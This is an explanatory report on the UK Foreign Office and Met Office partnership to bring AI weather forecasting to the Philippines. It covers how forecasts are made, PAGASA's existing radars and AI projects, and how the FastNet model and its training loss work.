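# The UK Foreign Office and Met Office partnership on AI weather forecasting

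## What the UK announced, and how a weather forecast is made

The UK Foreign Office and the Met Office have formed a partnership to help countries exposed to extreme weather forecast it with artificial intelligence (AI). The Foreign Office, formally the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), runs British diplomacy and overseas aid. The Met Office is the UK's national weather service and issues the country's official forecasts and warnings. The two announced the partnership on 22 June 2026, during London Climate Action Week, a yearly series of climate events, and named the Philippines as the first country they would work in.

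For decades, weather services have forecast with physics-based models, computer programs that solve equations for the atmosphere's motion, heat and moisture. An AI weather model forecasts from patterns learned from decades of past weather data instead of solving these equations. Once trained, it runs on far smaller machines, so a weather service that cannot afford a supercomputer may still be able to run an AI model. That possibility is much of the partnership's appeal.

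### What the two bodies promised

Most of what the public knows about the partnership comes from one press release, the FCDO's *UK launches new AI partnership to boost climate security*, in which the department listed four activities. UK experts will share data, share models, strengthen capacity and give technical training. The countries are to be those that climate change affects most, including parts of Africa, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific. The FCDO chose the Philippines to begin with because so many people live along its coast and because the country lies in the middle of the western Pacific typhoon belt. (A typhoon is the same kind of storm as a hurricane.)

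The Met Office brings the science and the daily practice of forecasting. It has done such work abroad with the FCDO before, through Weather and Climate Information Services (WISER), a programme dating from 2015, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government to use AI to improve global preparation for climate shocks* (2026). The FCDO brings its embassies, including the one in Manila, and its contacts with governments and British technology firms. Simon Brown, the Met Office's acting chief executive, described a similar division of labour in *Turning science into action*, a blog post on the launch, crediting the FCDO with diplomatic reach, political insight and knowledge of development work.

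The partner country's national weather service is also involved, because it has to use whatever the UK sends. In the Philippines that is PAGASA, which already has forecasting systems and staff. The FCDO wrote of helping "meteorological services in different countries" but did not name PAGASA, and it quoted only Brown and the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper.

The four activities are described too loosely to show what a forecaster in Manila would actually receive. "Sharing models" could mean giving PAGASA a trained program to run on its own computers, or running the program in Britain and sending the finished forecasts. If PAGASA has the program, it can keep using it after the partnership ends instead of depending on someone to send forecasts. "Capacity" could mean computers or people. "AI forecasting" is also a loose term. In its own plans, the Met Office lists possible uses of AI at every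 stage of the process, from checking observations for errors to tailoring forecasts for particular customers. Here the term most likely refers to an AI weather model, since Brown said in the release that machine learning can deliver forecasts faster, more accurately and much more cheaply than existing models do.

### What they left out

The FCDO gave no budget for the partnership, named no AI model, set no timetable and published no targets.

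The department gave no budget for the partnership, though it gave one for everything else it announced that day. It committed £88 million to extending Transforming Energy Access, a programme that brings clean electricity to communities in Africa, South Asia and the Indo-Pacific, £39 million to SCALE, a new research programme on adapting to climate change, and £3 million to a facility that helps vulnerable countries take out disaster insurance. For the forecasting partnership, it described only help in kind, such as expertise, training and diplomatic access. The Independent's *UK to fund AI weather forecasting* (2026) gives no sum either, despite its headline. Without a figure, nobody outside government can tell whether the partnership has new money or is a new name for work that existing programmes already fund.

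The same article is the only source for a timetable. The Independent reported that the two bodies would bring AI forecasting to some South-East Asian and African countries "in the coming months". The FCDO has not published this commitment. In the official release, the same phrase and regions describe when and where El Niño would bring extreme weather. The newspaper may have had a briefing, or it may have merged two sentences from the release.

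The obvious candidate for the model is FastNet, which the Met Office is developing with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. But neither the FCDO nor the Met Office said in June that the Philippines would get it. The partnership has no targets, such as a number of people to reach or an extra day's notice of a typhoon's landfall, so it will be hard to judge later whether it succeeded.

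An earlier Met Office agreement was more specific. In July 2017 the Met Office and PAGASA signed a three-year research agreement, with an indicative £2 million from the UK and an equivalent contribution from the Philippines, according to DevelopmentAid's *Met Office and DOST PAGASA partners to enhance weather services*.

No later ministerial statement, parliamentary answer or published agreement known by early December 2026 fills these gaps. Lord Vallance, a science minister, told Parliament in July 2025 that the Met Office was developing and assessing AI forecasting systems, including FastNet (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), but that was almost a year before the partnership began. If the FCDO has recorded a budget anywhere, it is most likely in DevTracker, the government's public database of aid projects, or in the department's annual reports.

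### The reasons given: El Niño and British prices

An approaching El Niño made the partnership urgent. El Niño is a natural warming of the central and eastern Pacific along the equator that happens every few years. In ordinary years, the trade winds push warm surface water west towards Indonesia and the Philippines, where it produces cloud and rain. During an El Niño, those winds weaken, and the warm water spreads back east, taking much of the rain with it. The western Pacific tends to become dry while other regions flood, and heat released by the ocean raises temperatures around the world.

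In June forecasters were predicting an El Niño of possibly record strength, and the prediction has held up well. Most of the equatorial Pacific was still cooler than average through February 2026, according to the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The central and eastern Pacific began to warm in mid-April. By 12 November the stretch of ocean that forecasters watch most closely was 2.5°C above average, according to the Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026), and rainfall had already decreased over Indonesia.

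On 3 December the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's agency for weather and climate, called this El Niño the strongest since modern records began in 1950. The WMO's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) puts the peak in December or January and the chance of El Niño conditions lasting through March at nearly 100%. NOAA's latest analysis still had the event short of a record, according to ABC News' *El Nino reaches record strength, will continue to bring impacts* (2026), and in November its forecasters had put the chance of a record at about 60%. The disagreement may come partly from how NOAA measures El Niño. It uses a three-month average, which lags behind a peak, and its index compares this part of the Pacific with the tropics as a whole, so a general warming of the oceans does not count towards a record.

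El Niño is nonetheless a weaker argument for this project than the FCDO suggested. Xinhua's *Record-breaking El Nino set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) reported that the WMO expects widespread warmth and too little rain in Southeast Asia, with strain on farming and water supplies and a higher risk of wildfire. Drought builds up over months, but the AI models that weather services use for daily forecasting look ahead only about ten days to two weeks. Seasonal outlooks come from different systems. The timing is also awkward, because El Niño was due to peak about half a year after the announcement, which set no dates. Typhoons are a better argument, because they threaten the Philippines every year, with or without El Niño, and a weather model can give a few days' notice of where one will land.

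Cooper argued that disasters abroad disrupt trade and supply chains and raise food and energy prices worldwide, and the FCDO presented the partnership as a boost to Britain's own climate and economic security. The FCDO also placed the work within an approach to development that stresses trade and investment over traditional aid, at a time when the government was cutting its aid budget. Cooper's argument is reasonable in outline, but the FCDO offered no figures to support it. A better typhoon forecast in the Philippines would lower bills in Britain only if people acted on it, losses fell as a result, and the goods saved were ones that British buyers or their suppliers depend on. The case that better warnings protect people in the Philippines is simpler because it doesn't depend on effects on the British economy.

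### From observations to a warning

Every forecast starts with observations of temperature, pressure, wind and moisture from weather stations, balloons, ships, buoys, aircraft, radars and satellites. Satellites pass over the whole ocean but mostly measure radiation, from which computers work out temperature and humidity. Balloons measure the air directly, but weather services release them from few places and usually only once or twice a day.

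A model needs a starting value for every point on a grid that covers the area and reaches up through the atmosphere, but observations are scattered. Computers fill the gaps by blending the new observations with the previous short forecast, giving more weight to whichever is usually more reliable. Suppose the forecast temperature at some point is 30°C, with a typical error of 2°C, while a thermometer there reads 28°C, with a typical error of 1°C. The standard method weights each by one over the square of its error, so the thermometer counts four times as much and the best estimate is (30 + 4 × 28) / 5 = 28.4°C. Real systems do this for many millions of values together, and also use each reading to correct the values at nearby points. Meteorologists call this procedure data assimilation, and they call the resulting best estimate of the atmosphere's present state the initial conditions.

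From there the model works forward in steps, each starting from the state the previous one produced. Small errors in the initial conditions grow along the way, which is why a forecast for tomorrow is usually good and one for a fortnight ahead is often little better than the average for the season. To see how much the errors matter on a given day, weather services run the model many times from slightly different initial conditions, producing a set of runs called an ensemble. Forecasters can be more confident about where a typhoon will land if it comes ashore in the same province in 40 out of 50 runs than if its tracks are widely spread. With models that need less computing power, a service can do more runs. The Met Office's *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction* lists larger ensembles among the main attractions of machine learning.

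A forecaster then decides how much to trust each model, because models make recurring errors. One may predict rain too early in the afternoon, and another may smooth out a mountain range that causes rain. An experienced meteorologist knows these faults, compares several models with the latest satellite and radar pictures, and judges how uncertain the outcome is. The Met Office expects meteorologists to keep this role as AI is introduced.

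The last stage is the official warning, which a government may rely on to order people out of their homes. Issuing it is the role of the national weather service, and no foreign partner or technology company can take that over. In the UK, the Met Office issues warnings through its National Severe Weather Warning Service. It also sends detailed rainfall forecasts to the agencies responsible for floods, and its advisers help officials interpret forecasts when a situation is changing quickly. PAGASA issues the official warnings in the Philippines. A better model improves only one stage of this process, and it will not help much if the observations are poor or warnings reach places such as fishing villages too late.

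### Two ways to calculate tomorrow's weather

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and applies the laws of motion, heat and moisture to each one. Pressure differences push air from box to box, rising air cools, and cooling vapour condenses into cloud and gives off heat. Computers cannot solve these equations exactly, so the model advances in short time steps, recalculating every box each time. A global grid with points 10 km apart has about five million columns of air, and with 70 layers in each column there are some 350 million boxes. The steps are typically a few minutes long, because the calculation becomes unstable if air or a fast-moving wave crosses too many boxes in one step. With five-minute steps, a ten-day forecast recalculates all 350 million boxes 2,880 times. Halving the distance between points quadruples the number of columns and also halves the length of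 the step, so the work grows about eightfold. The Met Office's physics-based forecasts need so much computation that they depend on a supercomputing partnership with Microsoft, which AI Magazine (2026) puts at £1.2 billion.

An AI weather model is a large network of adjustable numbers, with few or no equations for air or heat. Its developers set the numbers by training the network on a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. A reanalysis may cover 40 years or more. The developers give the network the state of the atmosphere at one moment, and it predicts the state some hours later, often six. A program compares the prediction with the reanalysis for that hour and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After a very large number of these corrections, the network produces good six-hour forecasts for days that were not in its training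 data. To forecast further ahead, users feed each forecast back in as the next starting point.

Training an AI model takes powerful computers and a lot of time, but its makers do it once, and anyone with a copy can then run it with far less computing. With six-hour steps, a ten-day forecast takes 40 rounds of calculation instead of thousands, usually on a coarser grid. Each round is mostly multiplication and addition of a kind that graphics processors do very quickly. One machine with a good processor can finish the forecast in minutes. With a physics-based model, the heavy computing can't be done in advance, because the model has to work through its equations afresh for every forecast. A regional physics-based model needs less computing than a global one, but it still needs a sizeable cluster of computers to produce a usefully detailed forecast on time.

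The AI model still depends indirectly on supercomputers. It was trained on a reanalysis produced by a physics-based model, and the initial conditions it needs every day usually come from one too. The Met Office says supercomputers will remain essential for running physics-based models and for producing the data that train AI models. A weather service that adopts an AI model therefore doesn't need a supercomputer to run the forecast, but it still relies on a larger centre for the initial conditions.

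Brown's claim of greater accuracy also needs more care than his claims about speed and cost, which follow fairly directly from how the models work. His own organisation has warned that AI models do not yet fully capture the underlying physics and may struggle with rare or extreme events. One reason is that the most violent typhoons are rare, so the training data contain few examples of them. Another is that training usually rewards a low average error, which a network can achieve by forecasting a middling value rather than an extreme one when the outcome is uncertain. An AI model can therefore be more accurate than a physics-based one on ordinary days and still underestimate the most severe storms. Since the partnership exists to help countries with extreme weather, its partners would need to test the model on their own storms before relying on it.

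Putting an AI weather model to use in a country such as the Philippines involves six jobs, roughly in this order:

1. Find out what the country already has: its instruments, computers, models and trained staff, and where they fall short.
2. Choose a model that suits its hazards and that its weather service may legally and practically use.
3. Supply the model with local data and run it within the national weather service, every day and on time.
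4. Compare its forecasts with what then happened, and with the forecasts the service already had, before anyone relies on them.
5. Turn the forecasts into warnings that reach people early enough and that they act on.
6. Pay for all of this for as long as the service needs it, and measure whether losses fall.

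## Starting from what the Philippines already has

When the FCDO announced the partnership in June 2026, PAGASA was already testing one AI weather model and receiving forecasts from another. It had also worked with the Met Office for about ten years. How the UK can help depends on what PAGASA still lacks, which varies by hazard.

### What PAGASA has to forecast

About 20 tropical cyclones a year reach the Philippines or the seas around it. The stronger ones are called typhoons. Typhoon Kalmaegi killed 204 people there in November 2025, according to Newswav's *Super Typhoon Fung-wong latest*, and Fung-wong arrived days later.

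Forecasters first need to know a storm's track. The winds that steer a typhoon blow across thousands of kilometres, so even a model with a coarse grid can represent them. Strength is harder to predict because it depends on a ring of thunderstorms around the eye that may be only a few tens of kilometres across. A coarse model blurs that ring and tends to make the storm too weak.

A storm surge is a rise in the sea along the coast, caused mainly by a typhoon's winds pushing water ashore and slightly by its low pressure. Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 6,000 people in 2013, many of them in the surge that flooded the city of Tacloban. Weather services usually forecast surges with a separate model of the sea, which uses the typhoon's predicted track, size and strength to calculate how high the water will rise along each stretch of coast. A modest error in the predicted track can lead to a forecast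 that places the highest water in the wrong bay.

A typhoon's rain can be deadly far from its eye. The rain is heaviest where mountains force moist air upwards, and a slow storm drops more of it in one place than a fast one. The southwest monsoon also brings rain to the western side of the country from roughly June to October, and a typhoon that never reaches land can strengthen the monsoon enough to flood Manila.

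### Instruments and models

In the last hours before a storm arrives, PAGASA relies heavily on Doppler radars, which send out microwave pulses and pick up the echo from raindrops. A stronger echo means heavier rain, and a shift in its frequency shows how fast the drops are moving towards or away from the radar. In November 2025 forecasters used radars in Benguet, in the north, to help locate Fung-wong's eye, according to a PAGASA bulletin.

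For years much of this network did not work. Eight of PAGASA's 20 radars were out of service in December 2023, two of them because of earthquakes (Rojas, *Two PAGASA weather radars damaged by earthquakes*, 2023). State auditors counted 10 of 19 in operation in their audit for 2024 (Rappler, *COA*, 2025). Custom spare parts took at least eight months to arrive, and PAGASA was taking parts from broken radars to keep others running. It received no money for radar work in 2022, then 22 million pesos in 2023 and 84 million (about $1.5 million) in 2024.

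The radar network has since recovered faster than PAGASA expected. In September 2025 its administrator, Nathaniel Servando, told senators that 11 radars were working and that he hoped to complete two more by the end of 2026 (BusinessWorld, *DoST seeks more Doppler radars for weather monitoring*, 2025). By 30 October 2026 PAGASA had 18 working, with two more on the way and another two planned (Macababbad, *PAGASA eyes installation of 22 Doppler radars*, 2026). Repairs to old radars may explain part of the increase. One of the new radars, opened in Iloilo in March, uses a long wavelength that can penetrate intense rain (PAGASA, 2026).

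Ground stations are still sparse in places. Davao Oriental, a province on the Pacific coast of Mindanao, has only a few, and PAGASA's regional office has proposed one more at a cost of 20 to 25 million pesos (roughly $330,000 to $410,000), according to SunStar's *Pagasa to build weather monitoring stations in Davao Oriental*. The Manila Observatory, a research institute, has 116 automatic stations of its own, but its *ECW Magazine* (2024) describes getting their readings to its central databases on time as "a perennial challenge". Late readings can still help to train a model or check a forecast, but they cannot improve the initial conditions of a forecast that has already run. PAGASA's own stations send readings in near real time to a public map called PANaHON, according to PTV News' *PAGASA unveils revamped PANaHON Alert System for improved access* (2025).

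PAGASA forecasts with two versions of WRF (Weather Research and Forecasting), a physics-based model that American institutions developed and anyone may use. One version has grid points 12 km apart and forecasts six or seven days ahead, while the other has them 3 km apart and forecasts about two days ahead. These figures come from a forum post by Graison Clark Trieste, a user of the weather site Windy, citing PAGASA's website. The figures for the finer version, which takes three hours to run, agree with what Servando has said about it.

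In October 2025, Servando listed the weak points: uncertainty, short lead times for extreme events such as flash floods, and weather that varies over small areas, according to GMA News' *PAGASA*. He also said that using AI would require enough computing power and storage, as well as continued training, according to Daily Tribune's *PAGASA says AI aids forecasts, won’t replace meteorologists* (2025).

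At a budget hearing the year before, Senator Juan Miguel Zubiri asked why weather services in Europe and elsewhere in South-East Asia could tell people what time of day it would rain when PAGASA apparently could not. The science secretary, Renato Solidum, replied that a continent is easier to forecast than an archipelago, according to ABS-CBN News' *PAGASA to use artificial intelligence*. Sea breezes and mountains do set off afternoon storms on each island that a 12 km grid barely captures. But his reply doesn't fully answer the comparison with the rest of South-East Asia, which has other archipelagos.

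### The AI projects already under way

PAGASA's most ambitious AI project is AI-Weather Forecasting for a Resilient Philippines (AI4RP), which it runs with Atmo, a US company that builds AI weather models. PAGASA's parent body, the Department of Science and Technology (DOST), signed an agreement with Atmo in 2023, and Atmo launched a first system in 2024, according to the department's technology institute, DOST-ASTI (2025). That October, Atmo announced a multi-year commercial agreement. In February 2025, the two agencies agreed to give Atmo access to the country's past weather data to train later versions. Atmo also taught government staff how to prepare data for the model and analyse its performance.

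The project aims to reduce the grid spacing from 3 km to 2 km, extend forecasts from two days to 14, and cut the running time from three hours to 15 minutes. The running time is the easiest target to believe, since trained AI models need so little computing. The other two are less impressive than they look, because a finer grid can show a small storm in the wrong place, and a 14-day forecast may stop being useful long before day 14.

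PAGASA has been comparing Atmo's model with its physics-based ones, but DOST-ASTI gave no results. In October 2025, when Atmo's system had been online for at least ten months, Servando still described the work as "verifying the potential use" of AI models, according to GMA News. He gave no scores either.

PAGASA gets its other main AI forecasts ready-made. On 4 November 2025 it signed an agreement with Weathernews, a Japanese forecasting company it had worked with since 2015. Weathernews supplies AI forecasts of typhoons, heavy rain and floods, along with Google's cyclone and flood models, according to Weathernews' *Signing an MOU with PAGASA (Philippines) to contribute to damage reduction*. Google's cyclone model has done very well on Atlantic hurricanes. Google's article in the Manila Bulletin, *Google's AI models are helping forecast extreme weather in the Philippines* (2025), described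 its models as part of the forecasters' toolkit but did not report how well they had done in the Philippines or how much PAGASA relied on them. The agreement also provides for technical sharing and training, but PAGASA is mainly getting finished forecasts, and it would lose them if either company stopped supplying them.

Cris Gino Mesias and Gerry Bagtasa of the University of the Philippines have built something much smaller, a model trained on the tracks of past tropical cyclones and the rain that fell during each one. Given a track, it estimates how much rain will fall and where, and it runs within minutes on a laptop. The model's predictions depend most on the storm's distance and duration. Bagtasa said that in tests it was about as skilful as a physics-based model the team regularly uses, and better for extreme rainfall (Patron, 2025, *UPD Study Uses AI Model to Predict Tropical Cyclone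 Rainfall*).

That result is encouraging, because AI weather models tend to underestimate extremes. This one may do better because it was trained only on tropical cyclones, so its training data contained a larger share of very heavy rain. But Patron gives no scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear. To forecast a coming storm, the model also needs a separate forecast of the storm's track, and if that track is wrong, it will put the rain in the wrong place. Bagtasa called the model "not perfect" and offered it as an addition to existing rainfall models.

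In June 2026, days before the British announcement, Japan's aid agency, JICA, agreed to give DOST four months of technical help with GATES, a platform meant to bring together scattered data from PAGASA, the national volcanology institute and other agencies (Newsbytes.PH, *PH, Japan team up on AI-ready disaster risk data platform*, 2026). GATES is a three-year programme (Sagcal, *DOST partners with Japan agency for AI disaster analytics*, 2026). It does not forecast the weather, but its possible uses include estimating a typhoon's impact and planning evacuations, and both would need a weather forecast to start from.

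In *AI supercharges satellite data for proactive disaster risk management in the Philippines*, Servando told Ocampo about several smaller AI projects at PAGASA. Other public bodies have their own projects. The Department of Agriculture works with a US company, Tomorrow.io, according to The Manila Times' *AI-powered weather forecasting now available to Filipino farmers* (2026). In August 2026, after the British announcement, the government released 1 billion pesos to the University of the Philippines for flood forecasting, according to Xinhua's *Philippine government boosts AI flood forecasting with 1-bln-peso funding* (2026). That is more than twice the 450 million pesos for buying and repairing radars in the 2026 spending plan.

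| Project | Who runs it | Purpose | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | PAGASA | Analyse large volumes of weather data to improve forecasts and detect hazards | 2020 | Ocampo |
| AI-TEWS | PAGASA | Predict how tropical cyclones will behave | Apparently 2020 | Ocampo |
| Laoag River Basin system | PAGASA | Forecast floods and warn of them | 2023 | Ocampo |
| AI-SWaMP | PAGASA | Monitor and predict water resources | Ongoing | Ocampo |
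| Farm forecasts | Department of Agriculture and Tomorrow.io | Advise farmers on irrigation and pesticides, plot by plot | February 2026 | The Manila Times |
| Project NOAH | University of the Philippines | Assess hazards in real time and predict floods | New money in August 2026 | Xinhua |

### Ten years of work with the Met Office

The Met Office's earlier work with PAGASA centred on physics-based models. According to PreventionWeb's *Enhancing preparedness and response in the Philippines*, the Met Office ran a pilot project in high-resolution forecasting of heavy rain for Greater Metro Manila. Its wider support consisted of staff training and both weather and seasonal forecasts from the Unified Model, its own physics-based model.

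The 2017 research agreement was part of the Newton Fund, a British programme that required partner countries to match the UK's funding. British and Filipino scientists would study how large-scale weather patterns affect the Philippines and improve local models detailed enough to represent individual storm clouds. They would also work on turning forecasts into advice, and the people who use the forecasts would help set the research priorities, according to a July 2017 UK government press release.

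This was the Philippine part of a regional programme, the Weather and Climate Science for Service Partnership Southeast Asia, which began in 2016 and also includes Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam. It was still active on 14 March 2026, when scientists from the Met Office, PAGASA and Britain's National Centre for Atmospheric Science visited the university institute where Mesias and Bagtasa built their rainfall model. They introduced SEA-COAST, a project to help develop models that predict coastal hazards, according to the Institute of Environmental Science and Meteorology's *WCSSP Southeast Asia and DOST-PAGASA representatives visit IESM for exploratory meeting*. The FCDO did not mention any of this in June, citing only WISER as evidence of its record with the Met Office.

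Public accounts of these projects describe aims far more than results, so it is hard to tell how much the projects changed PAGASA's daily forecasting. The two main models that Trieste found on PAGASA's website were both versions of WRF. If that list is right, it suggests that PAGASA used the Unified Model to supplement its own models, not replace them. A British AI model could easily end up in the same role.

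### The 2026 typhoon season

As of early December 2026, no known public report describes any work in Manila under the new partnership, so the partnership deserves neither credit nor blame for that year's forecasts.

On 23 August PAGASA warned that Typhoon Saudel might enter its area of responsibility, the stretch of ocean it monitors, as a super typhoon, which means winds of at least 185 km/h. The storm was then more than 2,000 km east of northern Luzon, with sustained winds of 165 km/h, according to DZRH's *Typhoon Saudel may enter PAR as super typhoon Monday*. Apparently the same storm, under the local name Obet, entered the area with winds still at 165 km/h, and PAGASA expected it to stay far from land and leave within 12 hours, according to DZRH's *Typhoon Obet enters PAR to exit within 12 hours*. It had not strengthened into a super typhoon by then. That fits the general difficulty of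 predicting a storm's strength, but PAGASA had said only that it might happen, and one storm is a very small sample.

Seas remained dangerous after Typhoon Rosal, the most powerful of the year, left the Philippine Area of Responsibility (PAR) on 24 October, according to *Effects linger over sea despite Rosal's exit from PAR* (2026). Five days later, PAGASA expected two or three more cyclones before the end of the year, Radyo Pilipinas reported in *2–3 bagyo, inaasahang papasok sa bansa bago matapos ang taon* (2026).

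As of early December, there was no known published comparison of PAGASA's forecasts for Rosal, or for the season, with what the storms did. PAGASA and the Met Office could still make one by measuring each forecast's error in storm position one, two and three days ahead, and its error in wind speed. Without a baseline from before the British model arrives, they will struggle to show that the model improved the forecasts.

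### What the UK could add

Storm surge looks like the clearest gap. Forecasting it is not a stated aim of any of the AI projects, though the Met Office is already involved in work on coastal hazards. An AI weather model could produce many possible tracks for the same typhoon, which a surge model could turn into a range of water levels for each town. Those tracks would need realistic wind strengths, which AI models are weaker at predicting.

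PAGASA could also use help testing the forecasts it gets from Atmo, Google and its own WRF models. Atmo and Google have an interest in praising their products. The Met Office has specialists in evaluating regional models, and one of them was on the March visit. But if the Met Office also offers FastNet, it will be judging its own model against competitors, so PAGASA should keep control of the tests and publish the scores.

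Britain risks adding one more parallel system. Suppose Atmo's model predicts that a typhoon will make landfall in one province, Google's predicts the next province, and WRF predicts somewhere in between. A forecaster who knows how each model has performed can use the disagreement to judge how uncertain the landfall is. Without records of past performance, a fourth model mostly adds another forecast when officials want a decision.

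The public can now see conflicting forecasts too. On 28 October 2025 PAGASA (2025) urged people to rely on official forecasts, in response to social media posts that cited online weather models and predicted a typhoon or super typhoon over the central Philippines around 5 to 7 November. Typhoon Kalmaegi then crossed the central islands on 4 November, a day earlier than the posts had said and short of super-typhoon strength. The accuracy of such a specific forecast, made more than a week ahead, depends heavily on luck, but people who remember it may trust the next such post more than PAGASA.

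Each new system also takes up staff time. PAGASA would probably need the same specialists to check that the forecasts arrive, learn how the model behaves and compare it with the others. Training for local governments and emergency responders in the AI projects had not yet begun when Servando spoke to Ocampo, and a forecaster could spend a month on that instead of on learning a British model.

Data raises a similar problem, because Atmo uses PAGASA's records under its own agreement and the Met Office might need another, with different terms and perhaps a different file format. PAGASA would do better to prepare one clean archive and let every partner use it under common rules, which GATES may eventually make easier. The Independent reported that British scientists would work with existing weather services, but neither the FCDO nor the Met Office has explained how their model would work alongside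 the ones PAGASA already has.

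## Choosing a model: FastNet and the alternatives

If the Met Office offers PAGASA an AI weather model of its own, it will almost certainly be FastNet. The version anybody can download has grid points about 104 km apart and does not forecast rain. A newer experimental version has points 1.5 km apart, but only over the UK. Other organisations already offer models, some of them free, with finer global grids, rainfall forecasts and ensembles, so FastNet is not the obvious choice for the Philippines.

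### How FastNet makes a forecast

FastNet's training data come from ERA5, a reanalysis produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that most European countries support. Daub, Dunstan and colleagues trained version 1.0 on data from 1980 to 2021 and kept 2022 for testing, as they report in *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025). They used one snapshot of the atmosphere every six hours, about 61,000 in all. Each snapshot has 72 weather values at every grid point. Seven describe conditions at the surface, and the other 65 are the temperature, humidity, two components of the wind and height of the pressure surface at each of 13 levels. The model also receives 13 values known in advance, such as the terrain, the time of day and the strength of the sunlight.

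FastNet is a graph neural network. A graph, in this sense, is a set of points joined by links, and the network passes numbers along the links. The 104 km version makes a forecast like this:

1. It encodes the weather onto a mesh. Each of roughly 40,000 grid points passes its values to the two nearest points of a coarser mesh, which has about 10,000 points. Each mesh point then holds 768 numbers that summarise the weather around it. The numbers have no fixed physical meaning, because training determines what they represent.
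2. It processes the mesh. Every mesh point combines its own numbers with those of the points it is linked to, 16 times over. Some links join neighbours and others stretch for thousands of kilometres, so information can cross the globe in a few rounds.
3. It decodes the result. Each grid point takes the numbers from its three nearest mesh points and converts them into a change in temperature, wind and so on over the next six hours. Adding that change to the starting values gives the new forecast.
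4. It repeats the whole sequence from the new forecast, 40 times for a ten-day forecast.

The mesh began as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. The developers divided each triangle into four smaller ones, and did this five times in all. They kept the links from every stage, and the long links come from the early stages. The mesh's points are spaced almost evenly over the globe, unlike those of a latitude-longitude grid, which crowd together near the poles.

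The developers first trained the model on single six-hour forecasts. They then trained it on chains of forecasts, each starting from the one before, because a small error in the first step can grow in later ones. Chains of up to seven steps, or 42 hours, made the longer forecasts more accurate. Training on longer chains made the forecasts smoother but no more accurate.

Daub and colleagues also trained a version with points 31 km apart, but the coarser 104 km version gave their best results. They scored both on a 1.5-degree grid (roughly 170 km), where finer detail can't improve the score much. On that grid, the 104 km version had smaller errors in 2022 than the Met Office's physics-based Global Model for nearly every quantity and lead time up to seven days. The exception was the height of the pressure surface about 5.5 km up, which the Global Model forecast better for the first four days.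 GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, was more accurate than FastNet.

The comparison favoured FastNet in two ways. FastNet started from ERA5, which uses some observations that arrive too late for a real forecast, while the Global Model started from the Met Office's analysis made at the time. The coarse scoring grid also hid fine detail that only the Global Model can represent. The developers wrote that FastNet needed more testing from everyday initial conditions before anyone could rely on it.

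### Why training blurs the forecast

The loss function is the formula that turns a forecast's error into the single number that training minimises. FastNet 1.0 uses mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the forecast and the true value at each point, with some quantities given more weight than others.

Suppose 20 mm of rain will fall in one of two neighbouring grid cells, with equal probability, and none in the other. A forecast of 20 mm in one cell and none in the other is right half the time. Otherwise it is wrong by 20 mm in both cells, a squared error of 400 in each, so its expected squared error is 200 per cell. A forecast of 10 mm in both cells is always wrong by 10 mm, a squared error of 100 per cell. Training to minimise squared error therefore favours the second forecast, which misses the heavy rain that is certain to fall in one of the cells.

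Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast that puts a sharp feature slightly out of place is wrong twice, once where it predicted the feature and once where the feature occurred. A blurred forecast avoids most of that penalty. Blurring usually increases with lead time because uncertainty grows.

The same thing happens to wind, which FastNet represents as an east-west part and a north-south part. If a 20 m/s wind is equally likely to blow from the south or from the west, the average is only 14 m/s from the south-west. Forecasting that average lowers the expected squared error but makes the wind too weak, so a typhoon looks less dangerous than it is.

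### The changed loss function

*FastNet* (Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues, 2025) tests three changes to the loss function. The main one treats each weather map as a sum of wave patterns of different sizes, from those that span the globe down to those a few hundred kilometres across. For each size, the loss has one part for the pattern's strength and another for the positions of its highs and lows.

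Ordinary squared error can be written in the same two parts. Call the strength of a pattern F in the forecast and T in reality, and let m measure how well the two line up, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for exact opposites. Squared error is then:

(F − T)² + 2 × F × T × (1 − m)

A model can shrink the second part by making F small, which means flattening the pattern. The changed loss, which Subich and colleagues devised, replaces F × T with the larger of F² and T²:

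(F − T)² + 2 × (the larger of F² and T²) × (1 − m)

Flattening a pattern no longer lowers the loss, because T² stays the same however small F becomes. In the rain example, both forecasts have the right average, 10 mm, so only the contrast between the cells matters. The actual rainfall is 10 mm above the average in one cell and 10 mm below it in the other, so T is 10. The forecast of 20 mm in one cell also has an F of 10, and its expected loss is still 200. An almost flat forecast has an F close to zero, and its expected loss rises from 100 to about 300. Training now favours the forecast that shows heavy rain, even though it puts the rain in the wrong cell half the time.

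The developers first trained FastNet on squared error, then trained it further with the changed loss. This raised its typical error by a few per cent but preserved much more of the fine detail. They tested both versions on Hurricane Ian, which hit Florida on 28 September 2022. The version trained only on squared error made the storm too smooth and its strongest winds much too weak. The retrained version kept the storm's structure in forecasts up to four days ahead, and its peak winds were more accurate from about five days ahead.

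Both versions underestimated how far the pressure fell at the centre of Hurricane Ian, probably because their grids were coarse. The developers also compared the forecasts with ERA5 on the same coarse grid, which smooths out a hurricane's strongest winds. The retrained model therefore came closer to the smoothed winds in ERA5 than to the winds people in Florida experienced.

A wider test covered forecasts, made three days ahead, of the strongest winds of 2022, those above 30 m/s at a height of about 1.5 km. The squared-error version tended to combine pressure that was too low with winds that were too weak. This makes little physical sense, because lower pressure at a storm's centre normally brings stronger winds. The retrained version more often made the whole storm too weak, with pressure too high and winds too weak, an error that forecasters can interpret more easily. It also showed signs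 of sometimes making extreme winds too strong.

Dunstan and colleagues tested a different change to FastNet on Storm Ciarán, which struck north-western Europe in November 2023. FastNet's forecasts had contained a faint, spurious honeycomb pattern that matched its internal mesh and was clearest in winds calculated from pressure differences. They added terms to the loss for how steeply each quantity changes from place to place, and the pattern disappeared, even in forecasts five days ahead. However, the change increased the overall error. At long lead times, the model put Ciarán's centre well to the west of its true position, which would be a serious fault in a typhoon forecast.

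The third change scores wind speed and wind direction separately and gives speed five times the weight of direction. Forecast wind speeds became more accurate, but the model still underestimated the strongest winds.

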